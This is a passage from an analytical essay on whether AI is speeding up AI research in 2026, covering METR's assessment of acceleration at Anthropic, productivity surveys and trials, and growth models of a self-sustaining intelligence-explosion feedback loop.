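Such a boost could be temporary. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of training compute, a company can increase it tenfold by adding 9% to total compute. Once it uses half, the same increase multiplies total compute by 5.5. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted on similar grounds that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. The ECI had shown no such slowdown by June 2026. Some readers thought that METR's 80% horizon had already returned to its earlier growth rate after o3, while the 50% horizon kept growing quickly.

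Extra compute also explains part of the long-run trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for about 0.3 of the 0.55 units of capability gained each year, and more training compute for the rest. Their estimate comes from three families of Llama models, and the algorithmic contribution could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Rising spending on chips could therefore explain an upward bend in the whole trend.

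Developers may also be improving models faster on the kinds of work that benchmarks test than on other work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic, since they rarely penalize mistakes or involve working with others, and that its human sample is small and biased. Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. Unrealistic tasks may therefore distort the level of the time horizon more than its growth.

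Figures from real research also suggest a shorter time horizon. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to these figures gives a horizon that grew from roughly 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. This is a crude calculation from four numbers, and the mix of tasks may have changed. The result is far below the 16 hours METR estimated for Mythos, but that may be partly because METR timed people who didn't know the projects.

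In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data. Naam finds that the time horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. The 80% figure is more relevant for work that needs to be right most of the time.

### The dispute over Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which includes internal tests. On that version, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

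Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up varies greatly with where its trend line bends. If the new trend starts at Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6, the pace rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of about 4.3. In the second case, the new slope depends almost entirely on the Mythos score.

Mythos looks much less unusual compared with other companies' models. An outside conversion of Anthropic's figures put it at about 161 on the public ECI, though Todd suspects that is slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line was at 159.6 that week, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 sixteen days later. A rise of six points in two months was large for Anthropic, but part of it was catching up, because Opus 4.6 had scored 155.0 in February, about two points below the trend.

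Todd thinks the most plausible explanations are that the result is a fluke or that Anthropic used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger, and Anthropic couldn't repeat an increase like that every few months. Todd also considers whether models learned general skills that carry over to longer tasks, or whether AI made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credits human research, but has kept the details secret.

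Todd had expected METR to measure a horizon of around 40 hours if Mythos was as far ahead as Anthropic's index suggested. METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval up to 55, which is compatible with both a large leap and ordinary progress.

The public scores of later releases fit a one-off jump better than a lasting fourfold acceleration. At 67 points a year, scores would have risen by another 11 points in the two months after Mythos. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 162.5 on the public ECI, only about a point and a half above the estimate for Mythos. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the older trend on Anthropic's own index, although it probably belongs to a smaller class of model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models can be read as showing a one-off jump, but argues that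 this reading fails once METR's findings on Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

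## How much AI has sped up AI research

Companies keep their newest models private, along with most of what they know about how they built them, so public scores are a poor guide to whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic let METR staff study some of this private material from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

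### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to passages that Zvi quotes, Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. METR's researchers also interviewed about 15 key staff, though the most sensitive topics were off limits. In return for the access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

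METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

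Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi uses their scores to argue against a one-off jump, because after such a jump the successors of Mythos should have returned to the earlier rate of improvement.

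The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The 1.4 figure is consistent with Anthropic partly catching up with its rivals.

METR lists further reasons why the acceleration could be smaller or larger than it appears, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of its text. It could be smaller because Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. For example, if its index rose 15 points a year before October 2025 and 28.5 points a year afterwards, growth sped up by a factor of 1.9. But if bad luck or a weak model had held down the early rate, and the company's normal pace was 19 points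 a year, the factor would be only 1.5. The acceleration could also be larger, because some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

The index also relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and performance on such tasks can overstate how useful an AI system is. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes by recent agents that pass SWE-bench Verified. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work, which includes much of research.

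### How METR inferred the cause

METR had to infer how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI, because nobody can observe how the company's year would have gone without Claude. It first looked at training compute. Anthropic's compute had been growing throughout, so it could explain a faster pace only if its growth had sped up, and METR is confident that it had not. METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on ever more compute. Some other input would have had to grow remarkably to overcome both.

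AI assistance was a plausible cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff described large gains from it, and METR judged the staff interviews and surveys consistent with a doubled pace. METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, with wide uncertainty, and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In the example where the pace rises from 15 to 28.5 points a year, AI would account for 10.8 of the extra 13.5 points. Without AI, the pace would still have risen to 17.7 points a year, so AI alone would have sped progress up by a factor of about 1.6.

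AI mostly assists researchers who remain in charge. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish pointed to METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

The 80% has a serious challenger. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, distinguishes the compute that trains finished models from the compute that tests research ideas. If AI lets researchers prepare twice as many experiments, the company has a strong reason to buy enough chips to run them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which

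software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here "labour" includes work by people and AI. If both inputs double, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half.

Much of this disagreement is about what to credit to AI. Anthropic may have bought the extra chips because AI made its researchers more productive, in which case AI helped to cause both increases. But self-sustaining acceleration, as defined at the start, has to happen with chips held fixed. By the same formula, doubling labour on a fixed stock of chips speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.46. Tadepalli's way of counting is therefore better for judging the feedback loop. However, the argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, and its actual spending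 on experiments could have risen by more or less. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, likewise find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave AI's share open.

METR's 80% also combines everything that AI does for Anthropic's researchers. Claude might save an engineer a day of debugging, or it might write practice problems that teach its successor more than human-written ones would. The public estimate doesn't isolate the effect of self-generated problems, and neither do the code counts, surveys and task records that other people cite.

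### What outsiders cannot check

Readers can examine the rise in the index, but much of the evidence about its cause is not public. METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they did.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it and so increase the risks that worry METR. This is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method, but it is harder to apply to aggregate figures such as the growth of research compute, which would help settle Tadepalli's objection.

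Zvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. But METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

The private data did change METR's view of what Anthropic had published. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration under way at the time.

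### From lines of code to research

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. This is probably the best-known sign of automation, but it is a poor measure of speed, because writing code is one part of research and people who no longer type code may spend the time reading and correcting it. One guess, in a Redwood Research blog post, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. A reader replied that good organisations check what they merge, so for this to be true, the quality of merged code would have to have fallen a long way.

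The quantity of code is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what this might mean for research, as a personal view that some colleagues reject. Suppose that

research output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*)

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If *β* is one half and other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times the research.

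This formula includes an assumption about how well extra code can replace other work, such as thinking about results. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Kwa varied *σ* and calculated what else would have to be true for code output to have risen eightfold.

| Elasticity *σ* | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
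| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will spend less time coding, so an eightfold rise in code output means AI has made coding enormously faster, which frees many hours for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code.

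The result depends much more on assumptions about what a line of code is worth. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and if the model also assumes that AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, it gives an uplift of about two. Some of the extra code is also for things people would not have bothered to write by hand, such as an interactive diagram of a project's task list. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of roughly 2.5.

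Research needs compute as well as labour, so an uplift of 2.5 or 2.8 for researchers speeds up model progress by less than that. Under Greenblatt's formula, 2.83 times the labour with the same compute gives 1.77 times the pace, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was still well short of doubling the company's pace of progress. It is also close to METR's later estimate, but the two are not independent, because both depend on assumptions about the same company's data.

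By Anthropic's count, Claude leads 26% of the company's research. This share is a better indicator of how much AI has sped up research than the share of code Claude writes, but it doesn't account for how much each piece of work was worth or how long people would have taken to do it.

### What researchers feel and what a trial measured

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures when asked directly. In a company survey in March 2026, the median respondent reported a fourfold increase in output. By October, users of its best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. Taken literally, a 12-fold rise in labour would almost quadruple the pace of progress under Greenblatt's formula, even with no additional chips. METR's figure of 1.9 would require only about a 3.2-fold rise in labour.

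METR treated the October answers, from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence, Infobae reports. People had put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing the survey's framing, small sample and coarse questions.

AI speeds up a project less than it speeds up the person working on it, largely because projects involve waiting. In an exercise where METR researchers pretended to have AI that could do tasks of about 200 hours, METR (2026) found that the remaining delays came from training runs, data from human participants and feedback from colleagues. If a project takes ten days of coding and ten of waiting, making the coding ten times faster cuts the total from 20 days to 11, so the project finishes about 1.8 times as fast.

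People can also be wrong about the direction of the effect. In early 2025 METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, and Kwa attributes part of the misjudgement to inexperience with them. It provides little evidence about how productive researchers are today, but it remains the best reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

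When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, the study missed some of the keenest AI users and many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. This was mainly because developers increasingly expected AI to help, but METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. In February, METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate of the speedup was probably a lower bound.

Between February and April, METR instead surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI. Kwa puts the uplift that participants reported at around two, and says that developers were by then too reluctant to work without AI for METR to run a randomized trial, the most reliable way to measure AI's usefulness.

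### Work that agents finish alone

OpenAI's success rates for agents working unaided are a more concrete measure, but how much time the agents save depends on how much time is lost when they fail. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, while explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 45 minutes. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours. At that rate, if the researcher redoes the failed tasks by hand, the average task takes about 2 hours 20 minutes, a speed-up of 1.3. At March's rate of 23%, it takes slightly more than three hours, which is longer than working without the agent.

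A small rise in reliability can therefore make an agent helpful where it was previously a burden. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and may choose differently as agents improve, so the success rate alone doesn't show how much faster a laboratory works. Agents also cost money to run. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. A loop that uses that much inference depends heavily on outside inputs.

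Google DeepMind released a similar chart, covering a single period, with its Gemini Argon model. Naam calculates from the two companies' data that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's time horizon are 41 and 33 times longer. METR had warned that experts work much faster than the people it timed, but Naam notes that this was supposed to explain at most a tenfold difference.

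This is strong evidence that benchmark horizons don't describe real research, but weaker evidence against METR's doubling, because a researcher can gain a lot from an assistant that handles many nine-minute jobs well. METR found that assistance was the main source of the speed-up at Anthropic.

### How forecasters and sceptics responded

On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. It is uncertain how much of that speedup AI caused, so the forecast is uncertain too. The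 claim that AI will go from helping researchers work faster to replacing them also needs separate evidence.

According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected less acceleration than METR found, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi was not surprised by METR's result and thinks people who were should ask what they got wrong. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extrapolations like this assume that the last parts of the job will be no harder to automate than the first.

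The frictions Nathan Lambert describes in his essay on "lossy" self-improvement, especially the reliance on a few people's intuition, are reasons to doubt that assumption. A doubled pace is faster than his near-linear picture would suggest, but it doesn't refute that picture, because METR compared only two periods, which is too few to show that progress is still speeding up.

METR looked at algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view changed several times as more information arrived. Lambert sees judgement as the bottleneck, which is harder to measure than any of these. Newsroom America reports that when METR added tests of judgement to its time-horizon work in November, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical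 arguments.

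## When a feedback loop sustains its own acceleration

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research at one company, the loop may not keep speeding up by itself. Sustained acceleration would require each round to bring more progress than the last for the same time and compute, which is a stronger form of the fifth claim in the argument from harder problems. Growth equations express this requirement as a number, which several groups have tried to estimate.

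### Three growth curves

Let *x* be ability, and suppose its growth depends only on its present level:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*^*k*

The exponent *k* measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. If *x* = 1 at *t* = 0, the solution is (1 + *t*/2)² for *k* = 0.5, e^*t* for *k* = 1, and 1/(1 − *t*/2)² for *k* = 1.5.

| Time | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
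| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

When *k* is 0.5, each doubling of ability takes 41% longer than the one before. When *k* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When *k* is 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into two units of time. For any *k* above 1, ability becomes infinite at time 1/(*k* − 1), but early growth may be hard to distinguish from exponential growth. With *k* = 1.1, ability at time 1 is 2.87, barely above the exponential curve, and it doesn't become infinite until time 10.

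The curve for *k* = 0.5 also speeds up in a sense, since it gains 1.25 in the first unit of time and 1.75 in the second. In the worked example with test scores, any such increase counted as acceleration. In growth models, the test is stricter: the percentage growth rate has to rise, which happens only when *k* is above 1.

The two tests can agree if ability is measured on the right scale. Cunningham and colleagues define ability as *C* = e^ECI, where ECI is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The growth rate of *C* is the number of index points gained per year. A steady gain of 15 points a year means exponential growth in *C*, and a self-sustaining acceleration means gaining more points each year than the year before with staff and chips held fixed.

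### Why a better designer may not be enough

Good inferred an intelligence explosion from the premise that a machine could design better machines. If a machine could do this, ability helps research, but the outcome also depends on how quickly the research gets harder. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model in which AI researchers run on a fixed stock of chips and each write one paper a month. The model starts with one researcher, whose first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers.

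If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, two AI researchers need 3 months for the second doubling and four need 4.5 months for the third. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If that pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take 8 months in total.

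In both cases each generation does more research than the last, as Good expected. An explosion occurs only if the work needed for each doubling of ability grows by less than a factor of two. If ideas get harder to find faster than ability grows, Good's conclusion is false even though his premise is true.

Economists usually describe this contest with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. (He is not the Jones who trained models to play Hex.) It has the form

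(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^(−*β*)*I*^*λ*

where *A* is the level of technology, *I* is the amount of research going on, and *θ* sets the units. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra research adds at any one time, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.

If both exponents are 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate, and doubling the amount of research restores it. With a fixed number of researchers, technology would improve by the same amount each year, so a steady percentage growth rate requires more and more research. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, called the returns to research, is the number of times technology doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

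If AI does all the research, and better software means proportionally more research, *I* is proportional to *A*. Jones's equation then becomes d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*), which is the simple growth equation with *k* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Here *k* is above 1 exactly when *r* is above 1. In the toy model, *r* is about 0.63 when progress slows and 1.7 when it explodes.

An *r* below 1 does not guarantee slow progress. Eth and Davidson consider a case where full automation has cut the first doubling of software to one month. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. With *r* = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the modelled software level becomes infinite in less than three months. Physical limits would end this acceleration at some point, but nobody knows how far off they are.

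### From efficiency to ability and back

Companies today have not reached full automation, though it is a convenient assumption, so Cunningham and colleagues examine each link in the loop. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, combines with training compute to produce ability, *C*, which then combines with human work to produce new gains in efficiency. They express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input.

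With human labour and compute fixed, and letters simpler than those in their paper, the two relationships are

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^*s* *C*^*c*  and  *C* ∝ *A*^*e*

Here *s* is the direct effect of past progress on new progress. It is usually below 1 because ideas get harder to find, and in Jones's notation it equals 1 − *β*. The elasticity *c* measures how much ability speeds up new progress, and *e* how much efficiency raises ability. Substituting one relationship into the other gives d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(*s* + *ce*), so the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

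*s* + *ce* > 1

Suppose *s* is 0.4, *c* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.8. The total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, so growth slows even though every link in the loop is working. If *c* rises to 1, the total becomes 1.2 and growth accelerates. Evidence that AI helps AI research is therefore not enough to show that the loop sustains itself.

To make the condition easier to measure, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI researchers and the compute for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. Let *q* be the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in ability. Then *c* = *λq*, and rearranging the condition gives

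*r* × *q* × *e* > 1

where *r* is Jones's *λ*/*β* again. A weakness in one factor can cancel a strength in another. If a 1% gain in ability adds very little research effort, even high returns to research will not sustain the loop.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a closely related condition, which compares how much an improvement raises research productivity with how much harder the next improvement is to make. The threshold depends on this balance rather than on a particular level of intelligence, so a very able system could be below it if the remaining ideas were hard enough.

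Self-written problems can affect this loop in two ways. A training method that uses them raises *A* if it lets a model reach a given ability with less compute, though this could be a one-time gain, as with any other good method. They could also raise *q* if each more capable model designs practice problems that improve its successor by more than the previous model's problems did. Only the second effect could make progress keep speeding up, and it would still have to outweigh the growing difficulty of improvement.

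The condition also applies only to abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that efficiency could accelerate while broader abilities, such as those that matter for most of the economy, do not. The loop could therefore run without the wide transfer of skill that the fourth claim requires, but the acceleration might be narrow.

### Estimates of the returns to research

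In Jones's model, if technology and research both grow at steady percentage rates, *r* equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used this ratio to estimate *r* from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' data on the United States from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research by 5.15%, which gives an *r* of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own estimate was about 0.32. On these figures, each doubling of American productivity required at least a roughly eightfold increase in total research.

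Software might be different, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls it arguably the closest available proxy for AI research. Erdil and colleagues used more careful statistical methods to estimate *r* for five kinds of software. In the table, linear programming means finding the best use of limited resources, and SAT solvers are programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. The range for chess is calculated from its standard error.

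| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but four of the five ranges extend above and below 1. Chess has the lowest estimate and by far the best data, with 255 measurements of the program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024 and daily counts of the tests its developers ran.

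The other four each rest on a single figure for the average speed of progress. Erdil and colleagues measured research by counting the people who published papers on each subject, which leaves out the growing compute that researchers used for experiments. If some of the progress came from that compute, the true returns to research are lower. With so little data, the results also depend on the starting assumption, which was a very wide range of values centred on 1.

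Even the much longer American series is weak evidence. Research and productivity rose so nearly in step that 66 yearly observations are worth only about three for separating *λ* from *β*. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that their measure of research had no effect on productivity. That would be an odd conclusion, but since the data cannot exclude it, confidence in Bloom and colleagues' figure has to come from elsewhere.

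The chess data also show a problem with the quick method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives a ratio of 2.4. The fuller analysis gives 0.83, which is on the other side of the threshold. The ratio is reliable only when both quantities are growing at a steady rate, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when it adopted a neural network.

Eth and Davidson nevertheless think *r* is probably above 1 for AI. They give most weight to computer vision and cite preliminary Epoch AI work suggesting that *r* is at least as high for language models. They also argue that efficiency figures leave out improvements in what models can do, so the true returns should be higher. But they acknowledge that the vision data measure the compute needed to train a model, whereas the workforce in their toy model depends on the compute needed to run one. Ho and Whitfill (2025),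 in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also see suggestive evidence of high returns, but think the data are too weak and the models too unreliable to settle the question without experiments.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the three factors. They take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to be tripling each year, so *r* = ln 3/ln 3 = 1. For *e*, they use the relationship between training compute and ECI scores across models, assuming that a better algorithm has the same effect as more compute. The slope is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points to a model's score.

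They found almost no direct evidence about *q*, so they calculated how large it would have to be:

1 × *q* × 6.5 > 1, so *q* > 0.154

Gaining one point on the index through better algorithms takes an efficiency gain of about 15%. With *r* = 1, research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency just to keep the pace steady, so each additional point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

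Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with Anthropic's recent history. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with the company's first coding agent. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

ln 4/16 = 0.087

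or about 9% per point. The product of the three factors is then 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research effort would have to rise by a factor of e^(16/6.5), or roughly twelve.

The wide gap between four and twelve depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole training process. The next table shows the results of their calculation for four of these estimates, starting with 2.5-fold for pretraining at the largest scale, with everything else kept the same.

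| Yearly growth in efficiency | Returns to research, *r* | Rise in effort needed per point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 3.2-fold |

At the highest estimate, a fourfold uplift would be enough. Other corrections would lower *r*. The calibration uses the same quick ratio of growth rates that overstated the returns in chess by a factor of three. Research effort may also be growing faster than before. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

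*q* can also be estimated from spending instead of surveys. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much they contribute to its research effort. Older data on the trade-off between better models and more copies suggest that one index point is worth 15% to 30% more copies of the same model. Multiplying this by the spending share gives *q*. At 30%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI for *q* to reach 0.154. At 15%, even the entire budget would fall slightly short. Developers don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

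In a note about the paper, METR describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and says the most uncertain link is the effect of ability on algorithmic progress. Direct measurement would help more than further calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomized trials of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. Giving some teams Opus 4.7 and others Opus 4.8 would test the 15% threshold almost exactly, but detecting a difference that small would require many teams.

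### Why the twelvefold poll does not settle it

In October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI had multiplied their productivity by about twelve. This happens to match the threshold over 16 points, but the match does not by itself show that the loop has begun to sustain itself.

The poll, however, was about a newer and stronger model than Opus 4.8. That model is probably more than 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the threshold rises with the gap. Anthropic has not published the model's ECI score, so the longer spans below are only examples.

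| Points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Uplift needed | Rise per point from a twelvefold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12-fold | 16% |
| 20 | 22-fold | 12% |
| 24 | 40-fold | 10% |

The answers are also self-reported, and small errors in them matter. If the true uplift were six instead of twelve, it would amount to 11% per point even over 16 points.

The poll also asked about people's productivity, and labour is only one part of research effort. Under Greenblatt's formula, which also counts research compute, twelve times the labour on the same chips gives only 3.9 times the research effort, or 8.5% per point over 16 points. Meeting the threshold over 16 points would take nearly 90 times the labour. The same correction cuts the earlier survey's 9% per point to about 5%.

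The average may nevertheless hide a recent change. The condition depends on how much the latest gain in ability adds to research, and models that could barely help with research in 2025 lower the average. A few months earlier, staff had given half the October figure for Claude Mythos 5. If the reports are accurate, that doubling was enough to cross the threshold provided the newer model was less than 4.5 points better, or less than 2.5 points after the correction for labour. Cunningham and colleagues also believe that *q* has been rising. The loop could therefore have been too weak over the whole period, as they estimate, and still have recently become strong enough or be about to.

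### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

Using a single number for ability also combines efficiency and capability, and the difference between them may decide the outcome. In models like Eth and Davidson's, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that enough first-year computer science students could then outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

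Both have to improve quickly. If AI becomes cheaper to run but can't do any new tasks, the tasks left to people hold everything up. If it learns new tasks but gets no cheaper, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work. Each kind of improvement has its own returns:

*r*(efficiency) = *λη*/*β*  and  *r*(capability) = *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*)

Here *η* is the percentage gain in efficiency from a 1% advance in technology, and *μ* is the percentage by which the same advance shrinks the share of tasks only people can do. *σ* measures how well one task substitutes for another. An explosion requires both returns to be above 1. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for *σ*, halving the share of tasks only people can do raises the maximum amount of research about sixfold. A company reaches that maximum only if it has enough cheap AI labour.

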